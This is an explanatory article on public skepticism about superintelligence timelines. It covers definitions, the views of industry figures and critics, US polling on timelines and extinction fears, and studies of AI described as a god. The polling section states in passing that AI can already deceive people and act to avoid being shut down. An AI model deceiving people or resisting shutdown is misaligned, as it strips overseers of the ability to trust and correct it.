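# Public skepticism about superintelligence timelines, and why AI is called a god or snake oil

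## What do people mean when they call AI a god or snake oil?

A superintelligence timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will far outperform the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. AI companies, academics, campaigners and professional forecasters all make such forecasts, and much of the public argument about AI is over how seriously to take them. People tend either to call AI snake oil, a product that does not do what its sellers claim, or to describe it as a superhuman power that is about to arrive. Those who take the second view often use religious language, whether they long for that power or dread it.

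Both verdicts were easy to find in the autumn of 2026. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he thinks AI systems no longer fall short in intelligence, only in know-how about particular fields, "plumbing and experimentation". In September the writer Richard Seymour took nearly the opposite view in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of human extinction are in effect advertising the importance of their work and its need for money. Two days before that article came out, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*.

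Seymour and Trump disagree about the technology itself, though they sound alike here. In a phone call to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Trump also said that AI is "bigger than the Internet" and will be the oil of the next 20 or 25 years; HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* has the fuller quotation. Trump thinks the danger is fake but the technology is enormously important, while Seymour thinks the companies oversell the technology as well. A listener can't tell from the word "hoax" alone which view a speaker holds.

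### The vocabulary

The idea of superintelligence is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. This loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). His argument uses very little of his definition, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines might be enough to start the loop.

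In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He left open what it would run on and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, a single brain outperforms them in many fields (nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). The definition requires breadth as well as ability, so a chess program that no human can beat falls far short of it.

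Even people who choose their words carefully differ on how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt its development, uses a definition close to Bostrom's. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, MIT professor Max Tegmark gave a much more extreme example: a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people put together. Others use the word for systems that already exist. In September, Trump proposed "super intelligence" to the United Nations as a new name for AI, a rebranding that Amber Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) treats as one more broken metaphor. When an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Elon Musk credited "super intelligence", as quoted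 in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but there is no agreed test for it. In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and Bender (2025) complain that definitions mostly suit whoever is trying to build it. They quote the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who admitted that he had no pithy definition. Max Read, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, found a more measurable definition. By the account he cites, an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. The vagueness is a problem for anyone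 who announces that AGI is near, but it is not evidence that capable systems are far off.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level, ideally expressed as probabilities spread over years. "AGI by 2030" is a poor timeline because it doesn't specify the level of AI or give probabilities.

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, or agents built on them. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that a large language model learns from a huge body of writing to choose a plausible next word, and builds sentences one word at a time. An agent is a large language model with tools that let it browse, run programs and act on the results.

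That column, by a historian of computing, also shows why a capability claim (a statement that a given system can do a given thing) needs its conditions spelled out. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. ChatGPT explained this perfectly. The historian then changed a word or two at a time to make six versions in which switching does not help. ChatGPT still advised switching each time, even when the host had opened a door and revealed the car. So "ChatGPT can solve the Monty Hall problem" was true for the famous wording but not for these close variants. That version of ChatGPT is several generations old, and the result does not show how current models handle the same puzzles. The column also argued that producing text word by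 word works against new ideas and insights, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of November 2026.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate.

Hype means claims that raise expectations beyond what is justified by the evidence offered for them. A speaker can sincerely believe a hyped claim, and the claim can later turn out to be true.

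### Four questions under two labels

Snake oil was once sold as medicine. Clark Stanley, an American showman, advertised his liniment for sciatica, sprains, animal bites, sore throat, toothache and many other complaints, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Snake Oil Became a Symbol of Fraud and Deception*. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, and Stanley was later charged under it with misbranding the oil as "a remedy for all pain". He did not dispute the charges and was fined $20. NPR (2013) traces the phrase's first appearance in writing to Stephen Vincent Benét's poem *John Brown's Body*, which it dates to 1927. The poem includes sellers of "snake-oil balm and lucky rings" among its crooks.

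Two things were wrong with Stanley's trade: the oil did not cure what he said it cured, and he lied about it. They need not go together. Had the liniment done wonders for sprains while Stanley went on recommending it for animal bites, he would have been a dishonest seller of a useful product. With AI there are more things to pull apart, because the product changes from month to month and affects people who never bought it. At least four questions are in play:

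- What can the systems do now?
- How fast will they improve?
- Are their effects good?
- Are the people selling them honest?

People who call AI snake oil mean that it can do little, that it is improving slowly, that its effects will not be overwhelming, and that its builders should not be taken at their word. People who call it a god mean that it can or will do a great deal, that it is improving very fast, and that its effects will be overwhelming, for better or worse. They also usually trust what the builders say. James O'Sullivan (2025) attacks this trust in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, where he describes tech "prophets" who claim that a God-like machine is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it.

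Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Tests under stated conditions are evidence of what AI can do now, and trends in their results are evidence of how fast it is improving. Studying its effects requires looking at workers, users, victims and power grids. Judging honesty requires comparing what people said with what they knew and stood to gain. Evidence on one question is often weak evidence on another. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* mentions the suspicion that September's warnings were meant to boost Anthropic ahead of a stock-market listing. If that is right, it is a reason to discount what Anthropic's staff assert without proof, but not results that outsiders have checked for themselves. Sincerity is also weak evidence that a claim is true. Seymour grants that the researchers who warn of extinction believe what they say, but he still thinks they are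 wrong.

An enthusiast and a skeptic can both describe the same AI model accurately by picking different tasks, because its ability can't be reduced to one number. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, finds that current systems solve advanced mathematics problems but make basic errors in multi-step projects and generate false information. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, say there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb.

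These answers can be combined in any way, and people do hold combinations that look odd. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) argues that AI is dangerous because it is unintelligent and companies have put it in charge of consequential decisions anyway. The technology columnist Casey Newton, whom Read quotes, accused critics of staring at the floor of AI's current abilities while practitioners raise the ceiling, a point that holds even if the floor is low.

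| Position | Able now? | Improving fast? | Effects good? | Sellers honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and harmful (Random Lengths News) | No | Doubts AGI will ever come | No | No, they need the promise of AGI to justify their debts |
| Perhaps weak now, improving fast (Newton, in Read) | Leaves room for doubt | Yes | Left open | Insiders see more than outside critics |
| Very capable, with dishonest makers (Trump, in NDTV and HotHardware) | Yes | Left open | Yes, it makes people and states wealthy | No, Anthropic's chief is "pretending" to be an angel |
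| Far from human level, and useful (Melanie Mitchell, in CBS News) | In some fields | Left open | Often, as in weather forecasting | Left open |

### Who holds what

Company leaders mostly answer "a great deal" and "very fast". According to The Week, Sam Altman of OpenAI believes the singularity, the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement, has already come. Musk had said the same a few weeks before, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". Huang, whose company sells them their chips, called such talk "made up", so people with a commercial interest in AI don't all agree. The leaders hedge about AI's effects. Wang thinks humans would struggle to keep control of unconstrained self-improvement, and he rejects the view, common in his industry, that the current path is inevitable. In the same posts he says he is proud of Meta's record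 on safety, which is the kind of statement the honesty question is about.

The researchers who warn of catastrophe largely agree with the leaders about how capable AI will become and how quickly. They disagree about its effects and about whether the firms deserve trust. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The researchers' main argument is about control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the companies cannot reliably control the AIs they have, and that future ones will be smarter and harder to understand. This argument does not depend on a near date. Tegmark estimates a better than even chance of losing control within "the next few decades," assuming an unfettered race.

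Critics of the industry agree that the companies are untrustworthy and that the harm is happening now. Seymour's list, as summarised in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), includes employers who use the prospect of automation to hold down wages before any machine can do the job, and data centres that consume vast amounts of water and energy. Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) rejects the choice between apocalypse and redemption because both stories draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons. These harms don't require AI to be clever, and ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that an unreliable system can do major harm if it has access, authority and too little oversight.

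The critics differ on how capable AI is. Seymour calls a language model a fixed function with no more inner goals than a thermostat. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, dismisses AGI as scientifically meaningless but praises AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a real success. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, fits neither label. He accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and he defends Coxon against smears, but he considers extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy.

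Editors still like to present the debate as having two sides. The news site Zeteo ran opposing essays by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the threat to humanity is real, and the technology critic Paris Marx. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that the companies are the greater threat, chiefly to the environment. Both think AI is harmful, but they disagree about what the harms are and why the companies keep bringing up the end of the world.

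A quieter group expects AI to bring ordinary technological change. Read, writing well before the events of autumn 2026, found that chatbots had become much more reliable since 2022 and that people with no stake in AI had found honest uses for them. He objected to treating a long process as a single moment after which humans are no longer in control. He would rather treat AI as a normal technology whose effects depend on the institutions it enters. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says AI will take years and perhaps decades to match human skills across the board. People in this group can accept nearly any single test result but doubt that it implies a transformed world, so rapid progress on tests alone will not change their minds much.

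Professional forecasters have the narrowest job. They put probabilities on future events, which commits them only to a view about how fast AI will advance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has written that superintelligence could emerge within 1 to 10 years. That range is hard to use without probabilities, because it fits both a 50% chance of superintelligence next year and a 2% chance. Kokotajlo also says that the present situation "is insane and must not be allowed to continue", so he is a campaigner as well as a forecaster. A reader may accept either his dates or his politics without accepting the other.

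## Does the public doubt that superintelligence is coming?

In the United States, where most of the polling has taken place, a majority of people expect someone to build AI that outperforms the best people at nearly everything. On some questions, they have given dates decades earlier than AI researchers did. Far more Americans distrust the companies building it, or want those companies to slow down, than think it will never exist.

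### When do people expect it?

The most direct evidence is a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years, and 49% thought superhuman AI would arrive within five. The institute calls the first figure a majority, but it is slightly less than half. Respondents first read a definition of superhuman AI close to Bostrom's: systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

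Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollsters' full analysis, suggests a slower timeline. It describes the superhuman timeline as "much longer" than the expert-level one, and reports that few people think expert-level AI will quickly lead to superhuman AI. Both accounts can be right, because the institute reported a cut-off by which about half of respondents expected each technology. That figure doesn't show how the other half answered, and they could choose 6 to 10 years, 11 to 20, more than 20, "never" or "not sure".

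Before asking for dates, the pollsters also told respondents that many AI researchers think the jump from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks". This may have led respondents to give earlier dates. To measure the effect, the pollsters would have had to leave the statement out for a random half of the sample. Few respondents expected a quick jump, so the statement didn't persuade everyone.

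Another question in the same survey comes closer to measuring disbelief. When asked how things would turn out, 67% of respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI, 23% expected something to prevent it, and 11% were not sure. Even 23% is too high an estimate of how many people doubt the technology, because some of that group expected governments to stop it.

Of the people who scored low on the pollsters' quiz about what AI can do, 31% expected prevention, compared with 36% of those who called their own knowledge advanced or expert. So doubt does not simply fall as knowledge rises. The quiz is also a slightly odd measure of knowledge, because full marks required knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. That favored anyone who had been following safety researchers' warnings.

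Public timelines were already short in 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent gave a 54% chance of such machines by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. To compare these answers with a 2016 survey of AI researchers, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The average crossed 50% in 2026 for the public and in 2061 for the researchers.

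It is now 2026, and machines do not do almost all economically relevant work better than the median person, since that would include nursing and plumbing. A 50% forecast gives this outcome an even chance, so it is weak evidence against the public's judgement.

Zhang and Dafoe doubted that different definitions explained the 35-year gap. They thought the gap was too large, and they said a 2017 pilot on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk had used the researchers' definition and produced similar results. The second argument doesn't work as they present it, because the pilot asked about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", while the researchers had to forecast when machines would be better than all humans at all tasks. The people in the pilot were forecasting something much easier, so their early dates can't rule out an effect of wording.

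Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, found a smaller gap in the same direction. The median expert in his survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, while the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

### Why does the public look fast on some questions and slow on others?

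In the spring of 2026 the order reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, that asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

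The same people also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The three groups almost agreed, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the public's median forecasts imply that it would double in about eight months, then take roughly another decade to go from three hours to eight, less than one and a half further doublings. The two medians need not come from the same person, but it is hard to think of a reason for progress to slow that abruptly. People probably had a recent number to work from for the 2026 forecast and very little to go on for the longer-range one. Before the survey closed, the research group METR, which runs the benchmark, measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

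Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the slow answer. Few people outside the field have any feel for an "80% time horizon", and those who don't may just pick a date that sounds comfortably far away. Vague terms can have the opposite effect. Even someone who has never used a coding agent can easily picture "superhuman AI", and people who picture a very good chatbot will give an early date. The pollsters' definition should have prevented this, but respondents may not have kept its six examples in mind through a long questionnaire.

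The answer options also matter. GovAI counts a forecast from all 2,000 respondents for each of the three dates, yet 12% of the same sample chose "I don't know" when asked whether they supported developing the technology, and 18% did when asked whether its effects would be good. It seems unlikely that people were more certain about 2068 than about their own opinions, so some of the probabilities they gave were presumably guesses.

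People can also answer general and specific questions differently within one survey. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. They mostly opposed AI in warfare when asked about it in general, but a plurality was in favour when the pollsters described how the US military said it had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. The specific question was not neutral, because it included the military's own account of how useful AI had been.

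The difference between broad and concrete questions doesn't explain everything. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how important AI will have been by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Even on this broad question, the public was the most cautious group. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the public's average was 7.25, against 8.06 for experts and 7.89 for superforecasters. An AI that beat the best humans at virtually every mental task would surely matter more than something rated just above credit cards. The people who expected superhuman AI within five years were a different group, so the answers may not contradict each other. But it's also plausible that many people who say "superhuman AI by 2030" mean something much weaker.

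### How many people fear extinction?

The share of Americans who see AI as a risk ranges from a third to three-quarters, depending on the question. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Politico used a scale that ran up to "almost certain", according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports levels of concern, and Yahoo and YouGov asked what was likely, in a poll covered by Android Central.

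| Poll | Date and sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | October 2025, Americans | "Somewhat or very likely" that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | Same poll | Risk "significant" or "almost certain" | 37% |
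| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026, US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 2026, Americans | "High risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

Concern is the easiest of these to express. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can reasonably be very concerned about it without calling it likely. The polls agree better when we account for how strongly people answered. About a third of Americans think the danger is large, and a further group thinks it is moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reaches a majority only by including the second group, though seeing a moderate danger is weaker than being terrified.

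None of these questions gave a date, so a fear of extinction in these polls doesn't show that respondents expect superintelligence soon. It does usually imply that they believe AI will become powerful. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% thought AI likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 60% thought it likely to help solve problems like curing cancer. Since 53% thought it likely to destroy humanity, at least 13% of respondents must have thought it likely both to help solve such problems and to destroy humanity.

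People also worry about risks other than losing control of AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In the Pulse of NH figures, 73% call the risk of hacking high and 65% say the same of many jobs disappearing, well above the share for extinction.

In the only recent survey covered here from outside the United States, Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults online, from 3 to 6 November 2026, whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. In Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control over AI real"), 31% gave the skeptical answer, that the fears were exaggerated, and 59% called them justified, which the newspaper rounds up to "more than 60%". Older Russians were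 the most worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, against 49% of those under 30. In the United States, by contrast, opinions of AI have worsened most among young adults.

### Do people think AI is overhyped?

The polling company Talker Research (2026) asked the closest thing to a direct question in a March survey of 2,000 Americans. According to Scripps News' *More than half of Americans are 'getting tired of hearing' about AI*, 30% said AI had completely lived up to what they had been told it could do, 48% said it had partially done so, 17% said it hadn't yet but might soon, and 6% said it never would. About 70% of this sample therefore considered AI overhyped in the sense that it has so far delivered less than people were promised, but only 6% thought it would never deliver. The company ran the survey online for its own purposes, so the exact percentages deserve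 less weight than those from a probability-based panel like the one behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, described in Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is hard to reconcile with a public that thinks progress is fake. In February, YouGov (2026) found majorities saying that companies were investing too much in AI. That could equally mean that people think the technology isn't worth the money or that they don't want it.

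Americans do doubt the quality of what AI gives them now. In that March poll, more than three-quarters trusted AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, asked whether AI does various jobs better or worse than people. The share answering "better" rose for only one job, helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%. Opinion moved very little in a year when AI systems improved a great deal on tests. Most people don't do research mathematics or build software, and what they see of AI may well have changed much less.

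Low trust hasn't stopped people from using AI, either. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that about half of US adults use chatbots, roughly a quarter of them every day. Trust depends on more than AI's ability. When Quinnipiac's interviewers told people in March that AI could outperform humans at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted a human involved.

### Distrust and opposition

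People judge the AI industry much more harshly than the technology. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to the Bentley-Gallup figures in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

Yet about half of the respondents in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and only 26% called the warnings marketing. Landymore concludes that the skeptics are a "loud minority" and that the public is mostly "buying" what AI leaders say. The first conclusion is fair, though one adult in four is a large minority. The second goes too far, because people can accept that a warning is sincere and trust the speaker less because of it. A chief executive who keeps building a product he believes might kill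 everyone is not obviously trustworthy. Several people in the Slingshot survey raised this contradiction unprompted when asked about Elon Musk.

Most Americans want AI to slow down, and fewer want it to stop. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The options a poll offers affect how radical people look. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In Politico's poll, where the main alternative to a pause was to keep building, 48% chose the pause.

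Opposition to superintelligence specifically is stronger. Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters in late September about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. According to Common Dreams, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence permanently when Data for Progress described it to them. These figures show that most people don't dismiss the word "superintelligence" as a joke, but they don't prove that the public expects superintelligence, because a person can oppose building something they think is impossible.

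Nor do most of these people object to AI as such. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, while 42% expected it to be bad. But 57% expected it to be good for medical research, which people would be unlikely to say if they thought AI didn't work.

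The public's skepticism is mainly distrust of the people in charge and opposition to how fast they are moving. Some people also doubt the technology, but that doubt is narrower and concerns today's chatbots more than future systems. It is unclear how much these attitudes would affect behaviour. Lakshya Jain, who runs political data for the magazine The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see the effects in their own lives.

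The latest of these polls closed on 6 November, so none of them can show how the Riemann Hypothesis proof affected expectations. Later polls may be harder to interpret, because the US government now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", and a pollster who asks Americans when superintelligence will arrive can expect some of them to think the question is about AI they already use. The Census Bureau now uses the new name in its regular business survey, with a note explaining the old one. In the responses from 19 October to 1 November, 13.9% of firms said they did not know whether they used it, up from 9.6% in the previous round, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

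## Why is AI described as a god?

Most people who call AI a god use the word because it is the most familiar one for a mind far greater than a human one. Both the people who build AI and the people who mock them use it this way. Only a few mean it literally, and very few think anyone should pray to AI.

### Who uses the word, and what for?

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015. Its stated mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The church held that a machine vastly more intelligent than people could count as a deity, and that people who acknowledged this would find it easier to live alongside machines. It had tax-exempt status, and some commentators wondered whether it was a tax arrangement or a joke. Levandowski closed it in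 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. The sum had not changed since 2017, which suggests the church was not very active. He reopened it in 2023 and claimed that "a couple thousand people" wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it. Even if that is accurate, the following is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use AI.

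People who build or fund AI usually use "god" as a metaphor for power. Ian Hogarth, who had invested in dozens of AI companies, warned about "God-like AI" in an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times and called for a slower race towards it. A few days later, Elon Musk told an interviewer that Google co-founder Larry Page had wanted to build a "digital god". Musk was recounting private conversations with Page, with whom he had fallen out.

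The god metaphor implies more than even the strongest forecasts predict. A god is usually thought to know everything and be able to do anything, while a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense might still have to wait months for the result of an experiment. Accepting that superintelligence is possible doesn't mean accepting that a machine could have no limits, but the phrase "God-like" makes it easy to move from the first belief to the second.

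Scholars of religion noticed the parallel long before chatbots. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared the predictions of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the present world is badly flawed, a sudden break is coming, and afterwards people live on in a perfected world with better bodies. In the AI version, people live on by copying their minds into machines. Geraci mainly explained where these ideas came from and what they did for the people who held them.

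In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025), who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, attacks talk about AGI as eschatological, meaning that it sounds like prophecy about the end of the world. He quotes Demis Hassabis on curing terrible diseases and colonizing the galaxy as a vision of paradise, and contrasts it with the apocalypse predicted by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Lindsay likens Yudkowsky's proposed ban on large training runs to the *katechon*, a theological term for whatever holds back the end times. The investor Peter Thiel uses religious vocabulary openly. He warns that fear of AI could lead to global tyranny under an antichrist, and he has named Yudkowsky as a candidate.

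Some users treat a chatbot as an oracle. On Reddit, a few people claim that God or Satan speaks through ChatGPT. Milder behavior is more common. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported in September 2026, 11% of American AI users said they had sought spiritual guidance from AI, and 6% said they still did. Another 15% had used it to study scripture, but that doesn't amount to treating it as an oracle, since people also use concordances and search engines for that. The anthropologist Beth Singler collected tweets in which people called themselves "blessed by the algorithm", usually because a platform had shown their posts to a large audience or sent them well-paid work. Most of them were presumably joking, but Singler points out that the joke fits, because an unseen system distributes rewards by rules that nobody explains to the people who depend on them.

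### Do people think about AI as they think about gods?

The most direct test predates ChatGPT. In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) asked 76 psychology students at a French university about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. They adapted a questionnaire about attitudes to God, so students rated, for example, how much they could trust each one to take care of them and whether they could see it as bad.

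Students who felt negatively about gods also tended to feel negatively about AI and robots, a strong link that accounted for about 43% of the variation in their answers. For positive feelings, the figure was only 7%. Gods and AI were therefore alike to these students mostly in their capacity to anger or disappoint them, and very little in how much the students trusted them. Feelings about humans showed no link with feelings about gods and machines, so a generally negative temperament doesn't explain the pattern.

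In a second experiment, Spatola and Urbanska showed 49 people strings of letters and asked them to decide as fast as they could whether each was a real word. Just before each string, a prime appeared for a quarter of a second. It referred to gods, artificial beings, natural beings such as humans and animals, or something unrelated. People recognize a word faster when they have just thought of a related idea, so if "AI" brings gods to mind, people should recognize words like "sanctuary" faster after seeing it.

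| Prime | Religious words | Neutral words | Advantage for religious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gods | 603 ms | 662 ms | 59 ms |
| AI and robots | 593 ms | 652 ms | 59 ms |
| Humans and animals | 645 ms | 653 ms | 8 ms |
| Unrelated | 660 ms | 662 ms | 2 ms |

AI helped about as much as gods did. The effects were large by the usual standards, at .16 for gods and .19 for AI in partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that an effect accounts for. But 49 people is a small sample for an effect measured in milliseconds, and some of the paper's other effect sizes don't match its test statistics.

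It is also unclear what the link means. Spatola and Urbanska suggest that people might group gods and machines together as "not like me". That explanation fits the questionnaire better than the word task, because it doesn't account for why "sanctuary" in particular should come to mind. Alternatively, people may have picked up the association, without believing it, from films and headlines that had compared AI to a god for decades. In that case the experiment shows that the metaphor has spread, but not why anyone first found it apt.

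*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations about food, mutual funds, dental procedures and other matters. Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God made people feel small, which reminded them that humans make mistakes, so they relied less on human advisers. They also tested whether God and AI appealed to people because both seem mysterious, and found no support for that explanation.

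The main finding then failed to replicate. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures, and found an effect not statistically different from zero. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five. At 0.03, reminders of God would explain less than a tenth of one percent of the differences between people in their acceptance of AI.

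In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) point to whether participants followed the instruction to think about God and what they already thought of AI. Both might matter, but an effect that appears only under the right combination of the two is much narrower than the one in the original title. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments. The original paper also drew on data about automated financial advice from 53,563 people in 21 countries, but data of that kind can't establish that thinking about God causes anything.

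Nine earlier studies had all found another such effect, that reminders of God make people take more risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two large replications, with 1,104 participants in total, that did not reproduce it. Experiments in which a brief reminder of God changes a later decision seem to deserve little weight until somebody else has repeated them.

Surveys of how religious people behave avoid this problem, though they can't show causes. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. Participants reported how religious they were, how often they prayed or attended services, and how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. The more religious participants were, the more often they sought such advice. The main explanation in the data was that they sought moral advice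 more often from many sources, followed by the belief that AI has authority on moral questions. Religious people who already ask friends and family about right and wrong may therefore consult ChatGPT in much the same way, without seeing anything divine in it.

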